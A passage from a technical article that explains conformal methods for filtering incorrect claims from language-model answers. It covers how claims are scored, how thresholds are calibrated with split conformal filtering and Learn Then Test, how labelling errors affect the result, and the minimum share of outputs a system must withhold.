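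Labelling more strictly than intended avoids this risk. If the labeller never passes a false claim, the extra term in the bound is zero, and alpha limits the true error rate however many true claims the labeller rejects. Chen and colleagues lean this way by instructing gpt-5-nano to mark ambiguous claims as false. One example in their prompt is the claim that Michael Scott, a character in the sitcom *The Office*, founded the Michael Scott Paper Company. He does found it in the series, but the right label is "false" because the reference only mentions his job at another company.

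Strict labelling makes the filter remove more claims. Suppose the highest-scoring false claim in a calibration answer has a score of 2, but the labeller also marks a true claim with a score of 5 as false. The highest score for a claim labelled false in that answer is then 5 instead of 2. If this happens in enough answers, the threshold rises and the filter removes more correct claims.

Random labelling errors usually have the same effect. If a threshold keeps 950 correct claims and 50 incorrect ones, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the labeller marks 95 correct claims as incorrect and five incorrect claims as correct. There then appear to be 140 errors instead of 50, so the filter becomes stricter. When *IntroConformal* flipped 15% of its calibration labels at random, the true error rate fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%, but the abstention rate (how often the system withheld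 its output) rose from 25% to 77%.

*SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that decides when to trust a model's choice between two answers. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the error rate stayed below the 10% limit in every setting. But with 20% flipped, the method accepted almost none of the model's choices in many settings.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a lenient labeller. If the labeller in the example marks five of the 50 incorrect claims as correct and never rejects a correct one, it counts only 45 errors. The filter then becomes looser and lets more false claims through.

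If the labeller's error rates are known, a program can correct for them. In the example with random errors, 14% of claims appear to be incorrect and 10% of labels are wrong, so the true share of incorrect claims is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Penso and colleagues apply this idea to ordinary classification. They assume they know the probability that a random label has replaced the true one, and use it to find the cut-off that would give the desired coverage of true labels.

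Correcting for labelling errors is harder for claim filters under the all-correct guarantee, because a single wrong label can change which incorrect claim has the highest score in an answer. A labeller's error rate is also likely to vary between easy and difficult claims, so one correction may not suit all of them.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines verdicts from several language-model judges into one calibrated probability. An optional conformal step uses separate data with trusted labels to turn this probability into a set that can contain "correct", "incorrect" or both. A claim filter could label a claim correct only when the set contains "correct" alone. At a 5% error level, on average at most 5% of all claims would then be false but labelled correct. The share of false claims could be higher among those the filter keeps.

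## Scoring how likely each claim is to be correct

Nobody labels the claims in a new answer, so a filter has to decide what to delete from their scores alone. Bad scores leave the guarantee intact but cost more correct claims. Suppose a model makes five claims about Marie Curie, who was born in 1867:

| Claim | Correct? | Good score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw. | Yes | 0.93 | 0.41 |
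| She was born in 1869. | No | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| She helped discover polonium. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Yes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the good score, a threshold of 0.30 removes the wrong birth year and keeps all four correct claims. With the random score, the threshold has to be 0.74, which also removes the wrong birth year but keeps only one correct claim, the 1903 prize.

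Random scores do even worse when the same threshold applies to every answer. Suppose each answer contains exactly one false claim, and every claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. Removing the false claim from 90% of answers requires a threshold of about 0.9, which keeps only one correct claim in ten. With two false claims per answer, the threshold rises to about 0.95 (the square root of 0.9), which keeps one correct claim in twenty.

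Scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. In most filters only their order matters. Doubling every score, for example, would double the threshold and keep the same claims. But the order has to make sense across answers as well as within them. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's baselines scores each claim by how many claims come after it. The first claim in a ten-claim answer gets 9, and the first in a four-claim answer gets 3. A filter that kept only claims scoring above 3 would keep six claims from the long answer and none from the short one.

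### Where scores come from

| Score | Access needed | Extra work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the claim's words | The model's token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Any chatbot | One short request |
| Agreement with resampled answers | Any chatbot | Several full answers and a comparison with each |
| Support from retrieved text | A search tool and a model to compare texts | A search and a comparison for each claim |
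| Classifier on internal activations | The model's weights and labelled answers | Almost none after training |
| Several models | Each of the models | At least one request to each |

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. The simplest score uses the probabilities of the tokens in a claim. Multiplying them would give long claims lower scores, so programs usually average their logarithms instead. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses this average as one of its scores for whole answers.

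Averaging a claim's token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a claim has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the 0.2 belongs to the name of a birthplace, the geometric mean is about 0.62, which is higher than for a claim whose tokens all have a probability of 0.6. A token may also have a low probability only because the model could have worded the claim differently, for example with "passed away" instead of "died".

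An earlier error also distorts the score, because each probability depends on everything the model has already written. If an answer says Lincoln was born in Idaho, the model assigns a higher probability to a later sentence about his childhood in Boise, so that false claim can get a high score. A correct claim that his family left Kentucky may get a low score because it conflicts with the earlier text.

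Scoring each claim separately from the original answer reduces this problem. Cherian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the question and the list of claims, asked it to label each one T or F, and used the probability of that letter to score the claim. This requires a provider that reveals token probabilities.

One can ask any chatbot to state its confidence in a claim as a number. Cherian and colleagues asked for a probability to three significant figures. But the model generates this number as text, with no guarantee that it matches how often such claims are correct. If a model answers 0.95 for almost every claim, its stated confidence is of little use for filtering.

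Resampling, the method in the Lincoln example, relies on a model's answers varying when it hasn't learned a fact. Mohri and Hashimoto generated the five extra answers at a temperature of 1.0 (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words) and had GPT-4 do the counting. The count allows only six scores, from 0 to 5, so they used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

Cherian and colleagues scored each claim by averaging 1 for every new answer that supported it, 0 for every one that omitted it and −1 for every one that contradicted it. A claim that three answers support and two omit scores 0.6, but it scores 0.2 if those two contradict it. Distinguishing omission from contradiction is useful because a model may leave out a true detail that its answer didn't need.

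When Cherian and colleagues tested each score separately, resampling and the one-letter verdict supported the strongest guarantees. But on medical questions, filtering by the verdict score kept far fewer claims.

All these scores come from the model's own output. A program can instead search a collection such as Wikipedia for passages about a claim and have a model estimate how strongly they support it. Cherian and colleagues used a similar check to label claims in biographies, finding the passages with a standard keyword-ranking method. If this check were used as a score, it would have to run on every new answer, and a true claim would score low whenever the search missed the right passage.

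A claim's score and its correctness label should come from different checks, or the filter will appear to separate correct claims from incorrect ones almost perfectly.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features tend to accompany errors. The features can be other scores, properties of the text or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier that uses activations is called a probe. Phillips and colleagues trained one on activations from the question alone to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Such a probe suits a system that accepts or rejects whole answers, but it could not distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones in the same answer. A claim filter would need activations from the claims themselves.

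### Learning how to weight the scores

When several scores are available, a program can learn how much weight to give each one. One way is to train a classifier to predict the correctness labels. The classifier is trained to be accurate across all claims, but the threshold depends on the few false claims with the highest scores. A classifier that is accurate overall can still give a few false claims very high scores, which is enough to raise the threshold for every answer.

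Cherian and colleagues therefore trained the weights to maximise the number of claims that survive filtering. Their program starts with some set of weights and repeats three steps:

1. It splits the training questions at random and sets a threshold on one part, using the current weights.
2. It filters the answers in the other part and measures how many claims remain.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly so that more would remain.

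The third step requires measuring how a small change in the weights affects the result. Most small changes move no claim across the threshold, so the number of surviving claims stays the same. The program therefore replaces "kept" and "deleted" with a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the claim's distance above the threshold. A claim just above the threshold might count as 0.6 and one just below it as 0.4.

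Changing the weights also changes the threshold. When all questions share one threshold, it equals the score of a particular false claim. Giving more weight to one kind of score then helps only if it raises the scores of correct claims by more than it raises that false claim's score. Cherian and colleagues use thresholds that vary with the question, which makes the calculation harder, but they proved that a handful of calibration answers still determines how the threshold changes.

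The researchers used this method to combine four scores, based on resampling, stated confidence, the one-letter verdict and the claim's position in the answer. They fitted the weights on 1,421 medical questions, then split the remaining questions 100 times into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. At an error level of 10%, the learned combination kept an average of 39% of claims, compared with 24% for resampling alone. It also kept substantially more than an equal mixture of the four scores, so part of the gain came from the weighting.

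These figures depend on automatic labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, supplied scores and judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. Another language model wrote many of the reference answers. The learned weights may partly reflect which claims GPT-3.5-Turbo tends to accept.

### Training through a smooth version of calibration

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* extends this approach to reasoning problems, where a filter should keep a step only if it also keeps the steps it relies on. An earlier filter of this kind used resampling scores and removed up to 60% of correct steps at error levels below 10%.

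The dependencies add more abrupt decisions. A step may vanish because of a change in the score of a different step, and the highest safe cut-off for a solution can jump. During training, the program replaces each of these decisions with a gradual one:

- Each step gets a probability of surviving, which rises smoothly as its score improves.
- A weighted geometric mean combines this with the probabilities of the steps it relies on. If any of them is close to zero, so is the result.
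- An average that gives most weight to the largest safe cut-off replaces the choice of a single cut-off for each solution.
- A smooth approximation replaces the ranking that turns these cut-offs into one threshold.

The program uses the approximation only for training. It filters new solutions with the exact rule, so the guarantee does not depend on how good the approximation is. On maths problems, the approximate and exact rules agreed on 90% to 100% of decisions, depending on the error level.

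The researchers tested the method on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition maths problems. They scored each step using a weighted combination of 30 features, including resampling, the step's position, its connections to other steps and whether it followed logically from earlier ones. They compared this score with the earlier filter's resampling score and measured how many steps were kept on average, out of about seven per solution.

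| Error level | Required share of error-free solutions | Share achieved with learned score | Steps kept, learned score | Steps kept, resampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 96.55% | 1.76 | 0.73 |
| 6% | 94% | 94.14% | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| 8% | 92% | 94.14% | 3.69 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 90% | 89.64% | 5.99 | 3.33 |

The paper's headline 141% improvement comes from the 3% level, where the filter narrowly missed its target. The result at 6% is better evidence because the filter met its target and still kept twice as many steps.

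Resampling failed on one solution whose 12 steps were all correct. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, and the model rarely used that approach when it generated new solutions. Some key steps therefore appeared in none of them, and the resampling filter deleted all 12 steps. The learned score kept nine, mostly because of their position and their links to other steps.

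Gains were smaller on FELM, a set of 710 questions on maths, science, reasoning and general knowledge. At the 5% level, the learned score kept 46.3% of claims, compared with 41.5% for the resampling score. At the 8% level, the learned score kept fewer claims than the resampling score (52.7% against 61.3%), but it also left fewer errors than the target allowed. Answers in this set averaged only four claims, and the resampling score already predicted well which were correct.

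The same study tested XGBoost, an ordinary classifier that combines many decision trees. Trained to predict correctness from the same features, it kept almost no steps at strict error levels, which supports training directly for retention. At the 9% level, false steps had a higher average score than true ones under the learned score, but the filter kept twice as many steps as with resampling. The researchers attribute this to the filter only needing to separate steps correctly near the threshold. Another possibility is that the weights fitted this dataset too closely, since only about 38 of the 202 solutions contained an error.

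The reliance on links between steps may not carry over to other problems either. The researchers treated completely hallucinated solutions as disconnected, which made those links more informative. They acknowledge the method may do worse on reasoning that is well organised but wrong.

### Combining several models

The combinations described so far used one model's judgement of its own answers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used three other models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, to estimate the probability that each claim was true. The answers came mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The three models often disagreed about which false medical claims to reject, so one could catch an error that another missed.

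The final score is a weighted average of the three probabilities. Noh and colleagues chose weights that let through as few false claims as possible while keeping at least a fixed share of the true ones. They avoided fitting the scores directly to the labels, because yes-or-no labels push scores towards 0 or 1 and make overfitting more likely.

They also proved a link between the accuracy of a score and retention, for a simplified filter with a fixed threshold. Compared with a filter that uses each claim's true probability of being correct, retention differs by at most

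C × (mean squared error of the score)^(β/(β + 2))

where C is a constant and β is larger when few claims have true probabilities near the threshold. If β is 1, the exponent is one third, so halving the squared error lowers the limit by about a fifth.

Their full method also has a different filtering rule. It ranks claims from the highest score to the lowest, multiplies the scores one at a time, and stops before the product falls below the threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. If the scores were true probabilities and errors were independent, the product would be the chance that every kept claim is correct. The size of the scores matters as well as their order, unlike in an ordinary filter.

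At an error level of 10%, Noh and colleagues reported these shares of claims kept:

| Answers | Noh and colleagues | Cherian and colleagues' method | Mohri and Hashimoto's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 50% | 31% | 2% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 25% | 11% | 1% |
| Specialist questions (ExpertQA) | 15% | 17% | 13% |

On the specialist questions, Cherian and colleagues' method kept slightly more claims, but 85% of its answers were free of errors, below the required 90%.

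The table does not isolate the benefit of using three models, because the new method also changed the filtering rule and set separate thresholds for different groups of questions. In a test of the scores themselves, a plain average of the models' scores let through fewer false claims and had higher retention than a single model's scores. The weighted average improved both results further.

The 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's method also needs some caution. Cherian and colleagues kept 24% with resampling alone on the same collection of medical questions, although their threshold varied with the question. Differences in set-up have a large effect, so retention figures from different papers are hard to compare.

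In a timing test on biographies with Llama-3.3-70B, asking for a probability took 1.2 seconds per answer, while resampling took 3.25 seconds. Asking three models would require three times as many requests, but the requests can run in parallel.

### Errors that a model repeats

Resampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. In one of the maths solutions above, the false step "The integer represented by the input is greater than 0" appeared in all five new attempts and got the highest possible score. The resampling filter kept all seven steps of the solution, even though it was incoherent. The filter using the learned score rejected them, partly because the false step did not follow from any earlier step.

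Phillips and colleagues studied such "confidently wrong" answers with a related measure called semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had an entropy close to zero on many trivia questions, and some of those answers were wrong.

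This limits how low the error rate can go. If 20 of the 100 answers with zero entropy are wrong, no entropy threshold can separate them from the 80 correct ones. A system that accepts only zero-entropy answers will have a 20% error rate, and it can lower that rate only by declining to answer at all.

A claim filter can delete every claim if too many calibration answers contain a false claim with the top score. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers, the error level is 10%, and resampling scores run from 0 to 5. The filter takes the highest score given to a false claim in each answer, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of these. If ten or more answers contain a false claim with a score of 5, the threshold is 5. No claim can exceed it, so the filter deletes everything. Taking more samples won't help if the model repeats the same errors in them.

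Phillips and colleagues' probe gave different risk scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and the wrong ones often scored higher. They compared the probe with entropy by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. On trivia questions, the probe was better for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844) but worse for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). The two scores were only moderately correlated, and combining them usually worked better than using either alone.

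Combining the probe with uncertainty scores helped most at low error rates. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, scores based only on the model's uncertainty could not bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting almost every answer. Adding the probe reduced the lowest achievable error rate. The probe was less useful on the hardest medical questions, where adding it to semantic entropy did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. The experiments covered short answers from models with three to eight billion parameters, so the benefit for long answers from larger models is uncertain.

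A probe helps because its training labels contain information about where the model is wrong. Retrieved text and other models bring in outside information more directly. Other models may have learned the same popular misconception from similar training data, so a reliable reference text is a better check for that kind of error. Search can miss information, especially about obscure people and recent events, so a low score may mean only that the program found nothing.

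### Keeping training and calibration data apart

Developers have to finalize the scoring method before they use the calibration set. The guarantee depends on the new answer's highest-scoring false claim being equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the highest-scoring false claims from the calibration answers. If the scoring program has learned from the calibration labels, it will tend to give the false claims in those answers unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low for new answers.

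In an extreme case, a large classifier could memorise the calibration set and give every false claim in it a score of 0, which would make the threshold 0 as well. The calibration results would look perfect, but the guarantee would not hold for new answers. The classifier would have no memorised labels for them, so most of their false claims would score above 0 and be kept. A combination with only four weights can memorise much less, so the damage would probably be small, but the proof would no longer apply.

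The rule covers every choice that depends on the labels, including which features to use, when to stop training, and which prompt to use to get confidence scores. Trying ten prompts on the calibration set and picking the one with the highest retention also counts as training on that set.

Cherian and colleagues used separate questions for learning weights and for calibration, as did Noh and colleagues. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* describes separate training, validation and test problems but does not state which were used to set the final threshold. If training problems were included, the guarantee would not strictly apply, and the paper's measured error rates would be the only evidence that the filter works.

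Overlap between two stages of training is less serious. Phillips and colleagues trained their probe and the rule for combining it with entropy on the same questions. The probe's predictions were better on those questions than they would be on new ones, so the rule may have given the probe too much weight. In a conformal filter, this would make the score worse, but the guarantee would still hold as long as the calibration questions were separate from the training questions.

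Training a score takes extra labelled answers, because they must be separate from the ones used for calibration. If the number of labels is fixed, training leaves fewer for calibration, and a small calibration set limits how low the error level can be set. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 labelled answers for each dataset. With so few, it makes more sense to choose a score that needs no training, such as one based on resampling, and use all the labels to set the threshold.

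## Setting the threshold from labelled answers

Once a developer has an error level, a calibration set of labelled answers and a way to score claims, they still need to set the threshold a claim's score must exceed for the claim to stay. The two main procedures in this field are split conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto use, and Learn Then Test, which Quach and colleagues use. Split conformal filtering gives a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, while Learn Then Test also limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces too low a threshold. Both depend on the lowest threshold that would remove every incorrect claim from each calibration answer.

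### Split conformal filtering

The procedure has five steps:

1. Score every claim in n labelled answers.
2. For each answer, write down the highest score of any incorrect claim. If the answer has no incorrect claims, write 0.
3. Sort the n values from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up. Call the result k. The k-th value is the threshold.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

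Suppose nine labelled answers, with scores between 0 and 1, give these values:

0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.72, 0.90

Two of the answers have no incorrect claims. For an error level of 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.72. The filter therefore keeps claims that score above 0.72. If a new answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.40, it keeps only the first two.

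| Error level | k | Threshold | Calibration answers that would still contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | None exists, so delete everything | 0 |

In the last row, k is 10 but there are only nine values, so the program has to delete every claim in every new answer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* gives the general rule that the threshold is one of the calibration values only if α is at least 1/(n + 1).

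The developer has to choose the error level before looking at a table like this one. If they see that 0.2 deletes too many claims and switch to 0.3, the labels have influenced the choice, and the proof no longer covers the result.

Only the highest-scoring incorrect claim in each answer affects the threshold, so a labeller can check the claims from the highest score down and stop at the first incorrect one. But this order reveals which claims the model was most confident about, and the labeller may be too ready to accept them.

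### Why the bound holds

The proof uses the rank argument from conformal prediction. Let r be the score of the highest-scoring incorrect claim in the new answer, or 0 if it has none. If the n + 1 answers are exchangeable and no two have the same value, the probability that r is at most the k-th smallest calibration value is k/(n + 1).

If r is at or below the threshold, so is the score of every incorrect claim in the new answer, and the filter deletes them all. If r is above the threshold, at least one incorrect claim survives. So

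P(no incorrect claim remains) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. In the example, the probability is 8/10.

Ties between answers can only raise this probability, provided the filter deletes claims that score exactly the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto's version keeps those claims, so their proof needs distinct values. They add a tiny random number to each score to break ties.

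Random tie-breaking can also keep a filter from deleting every claim. Suppose the error level is 0.1 and ten of the 99 calibration answers each contain one incorrect claim with the top score of 5. Without tie-breaking, the filter would delete everything. Adding a little random noise to the scores makes the ten fives slightly different, and the threshold is the lowest of them. The filter then keeps a correct claim with a score of 5 with probability 10/11. Because noise separates tied claims at random, a second score that carries some information is a better tie-breaker.

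The same steps work for some weaker guarantees. To allow up to three incorrect claims per answer, as Cherian and colleagues did for biographies, a developer records the fourth-highest score among each answer's incorrect claims in step 2. The other steps and the proof stay the same.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), which deals with keeping the steps of a model's reasoning before the first error, reaches an equivalent rule through conformal risk control. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which at most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1 calibration examples fail, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounded down. With nine answers and an error level of 0.2, that allows one failure, the answer with a value of 0.90. Subtracting 1 amounts to counting the new answer as a failure in advance, which brings the total here to two failures out of ten, or exactly 20%.

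### How far off one calibration set can be

The 8/10 probability is an average over calibration sets. With any one set, the share of all future answers that contain no incorrect claims after filtering may be higher or lower.

The true success rate has a simple distribution when there are no ties. We can replace each answer's value with its percentile among all the answers the system could produce. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true success rate is the threshold's percentile, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the result to Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction.

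With 25 calibration answers and an error level of 0.2, k is 21 and the true success rate follows a Beta(21, 5) distribution, with a mean of 80.8% and a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets give a threshold that succeeds less than 80% of the time, and about 9% give one that succeeds less than 70% of the time.

Mohri and Hashimoto measured a spread of about nine points, which is close to this, although it also includes noise from having only 25 test answers. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) separates the variation due to the calibration set from that due to the test set. With both included, the formula predicts a spread of about 11 points at an error level of 0.2 and about 7 points at 0.1. The test set contributes roughly half the variance in each case.

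Halving the spread in the true success rate takes about four times as many answers. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends around 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. At an error level of 0.1, the true success rate is then typically between 88% and 92%. For a claim filter, 1,000 answers with ten claims each would require up to 10,000 labels.

### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, choose the threshold with a series of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that the filter's true error rate is above α. A threshold is safe to use only if the calibration data make this hypothesis implausible.

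Quach and colleagues measure implausibility with a binomial p-value. Suppose the filter leaves an incorrect claim in b of the n calibration answers. The p-value is the probability of seeing b or fewer such answers if the true error rate were exactly α:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ b)

A small p-value means that so few bad answers would be surprising from a filter with an error rate of α, and more surprising still from a worse one. The procedure is:

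1. Before looking at the calibration labels, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the bad calibration answers and compute the p-value.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, the threshold passes. Move on to the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the loosest one that passed.

Take 200 calibration answers, with α at 0.2 and δ at 0.05, and suppose the counts come out like this:

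| Threshold | Bad answers out of 200 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | below 0.001 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 17 | below 0.001 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 28 | 0.018 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 32 | 0.090 | Fail, stop |

The filter uses a threshold of 0.85. For the row with 28 bad answers, the p-value is the binomial probability of getting 28 or fewer bad answers out of 200 if each has a 20% chance of being bad. The expected number is 40, and 28 or fewer would occur only 1.8% of the time. The procedure rejects 32 bad answers, even though that is only 16% and the target is 20%, because 32 or fewer would occur 9.0% of the time, which is too often to rule out a true error rate of 20%. The limit is 30 bad answers (p = 0.043), since 31 gives p = 0.063.

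### Why testing in order needs no correction

Running many tests normally raises the chance that at least one gives a false pass. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 candidate thresholds, each would have to pass at the 0.0025 level, and the limit on bad answers would fall from 30 to 24.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if it reaches and passes the first one on the list whose true error rate is above α. If the true error rate is above 20%, the chance of getting 30 or fewer bad answers out of 200 is at most 4.3%. So the chance of choosing an unsafe threshold is also at most 4.3%, however many thresholds are on the list.

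Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that pass are safe simultaneously. The developer can therefore use the same calibration data to choose among them, for example by picking the one that keeps the most claims. The developer has to fix the order for testing the thresholds in advance.

Learn Then Test does not require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens. It therefore suits guarantees about the share of incorrect claims, which can go up or down when the filter removes a claim. Because a share can take any value between 0 and 1, the binomial p-value no longer applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead use the Hoeffding-Bentkus inequality, which works for any loss in that range but is weaker than the binomial formula for yes-or-no outcomes. With 30 bad answers out of 200, it gives a p-value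 of about 0.12, compared with 0.043 from the binomial formula.

*IntroConformal* shows how much the choice of method can matter. It uses 400 calibration prompts, up to 20,000 candidate thresholds and Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. With δ at 0.1, the safety margin for a single threshold is 5.4 percentage points. Correcting for 20,000 thresholds raises it to 12.4. The seven-point difference matches the gap between the 10% level at which each threshold is tested and the 17% the method can guarantee. Testing a fixed list of thresholds in order would have avoided that loss.

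### The two procedures on the same data

Under the all-correct guarantee, loosening the threshold never reduces the number of answers with an error. Learn Then Test therefore amounts to finding the loosest threshold that leaves an error in at most 30 of the 200 calibration answers. If the candidate thresholds are spaced finely enough, this is roughly the 170th of the 200 sorted values. Split conformal filtering differs only in taking the 161st.

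With the 161st value as the threshold, the true success rate averages 80.1%, but it falls below 80% for about 47% of calibration sets. With the 170th, it averages 84.6% and falls below 80% for only about 4%. This extra protection requires an average success rate about four and a half points higher, which the filter reaches by deleting more claims.

The cost is larger when there are fewer labelled answers. This table gives the number of calibration answers that may still contain an error when α is 0.2 and δ is 0.05:

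| Calibration answers | Split conformal | Learn Then Test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 (16%) | 1 (4%) |
| 50 | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 200 | 39 (19.5%) | 30 (15%) |
| 1,000 | 199 (19.9%) | 178 (17.8%) |

With 25 labelled answers, Learn Then Test requires a threshold that would have left 24 of them free of false claims. The two procedures give fairly similar thresholds when there are 1,000 answers.

Both methods need a minimum number of labelled answers to certify anything. For Learn Then Test, the best possible result is no bad answers among the n labelled ones, which gives a p-value of (1 − α)^n. At an error level of α = 0.1, 28 good answers give 0.9^28 = 0.052, just above δ = 0.05, while 29 give 0.047 and pass.

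| Error level | Minimum for split conformal | Minimum for Learn Then Test (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |

A calibration set near the minimum size is rarely worth using, because the threshold then has to exceed the score of every incorrect claim in the set. If even one high-scoring claim is mislabelled as incorrect, the filter can delete almost every claim.

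Learn Then Test also makes a slightly stronger assumption. Its p-values require the calibration answers to be independent draws from one distribution, while split conformal filtering requires only that they be exchangeable. Quach and colleagues point out that the independence assumption rules out conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones. They also had far more data than Mohri and Hashimoto. In each trial, they tested thresholds on a fifth of their evaluation data, about 1,500 news articles or 3,100 X-rays.

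### Choosing sentences from several sampled answers

Quach and colleagues apply the threshold to a set of answers instead of one. For each question, their program samples up to 20 answers, ending sooner if a stopping rule is satisfied. It then assigns a confidence score to every sentence in the answers it kept, and pools the sentences whose scores reach the threshold.

For example, suppose the program writes three reports on one chest X-ray. Two include the sentence "The lungs are clear", with scores of 0.91 and 0.88, and the third includes a sentence about a small effusion (fluid around the lung), with a score of 0.35. At a threshold of 0.8, the pool contains both sentences about clear lungs but not the one about the effusion.

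This threshold is awkward to calibrate because the available sentences depend on when the program stops sampling. Three other settings control when it stops: how similar two answers may be, how good an answer must be to join the set, and how confident the program must be before stopping. Changing any of them could alter which sentences reach the pool and therefore the error rate.

Quach and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the stopping rule during calibration. For each calibration question, they take all 20 samples and count the question as bad if any incorrect sentence in them reaches the threshold. They then run Learn Then Test on these counts. They use the passing threshold that selects the most sentences on average.

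The guarantee still holds because the set for a new question is always a subset of the sentences that 20 samples would contain. Any incorrect sentence that reaches the threshold in the smaller set would also have reached it with all 20 samples, so the error rate in use can be no higher than the one the test controlled. A developer can also change the stopping rule later without recalibrating the sentence threshold, as long as the program never takes more than 20 samples.

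This makes the filter stricter than necessary. If each sampled answer independently has a 1% chance of adding an incorrect sentence to the pool, about 18% of questions would have at least one after 20 samples, which is close to a limit of 20%. But if the program usually stops after three samples, the actual rate is about 3%. A looser threshold would have kept more good sentences and still met the target, but the calibration doesn't account for early stopping. Setting the maximum well above the number of samples the program normally takes makes the problem worse.

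### When no useful threshold exists

A claim filter can always meet its guarantee by deleting every claim, so a failed calibration produces empty answers. Sampling for an acceptable answer has no equivalent fallback. If none of the 20 samples is acceptable for 30% of questions, no stopping rule can bring the failure rate below 30%. When no setting passes the tests, Quach and colleagues' procedure returns no setting.

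Collecting more calibration data helps only when the existing sample is the problem. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studies cases where the problem lies elsewhere. Kotte looks for the smallest share of outputs that a system must withhold to meet an error limit, if it can only show or withhold each output as a whole.

The argument takes a few lines. Let μ be the error rate if the system showed everything, and let p be the share of outputs it shows. Among the outputs it shows, the error rate may be at most α, so these contribute at most αp to the total. The outputs it withholds contribute at most 1 − p, which happens if all of them are wrong. Therefore

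μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and, after rearranging,

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In one of Kotte's examples, a model with 72 billion parameters has an average error of 24% when it picks out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Reducing the error among the outputs shown to 10% requires withholding at least 15.6% of outputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average error of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%. These minimums assume a score that ranks outputs perfectly, so that the worst are withheld first. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error among the outputs shown equals the model's average error at every threshold, so the only way to meet the 10% target is to show nothing.

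The inequality is elementary, as Kotte says, but his experiments suggest that it often matters. He tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, using six open models and tasks that included question answering and multiple-choice exams. At limits of 20% or below, Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold in 51 cases, and an inequality that accounts for how much the errors vary certified one in 72. A method based on betting did best, with 80, but still failed in almost nine cases out of ten.

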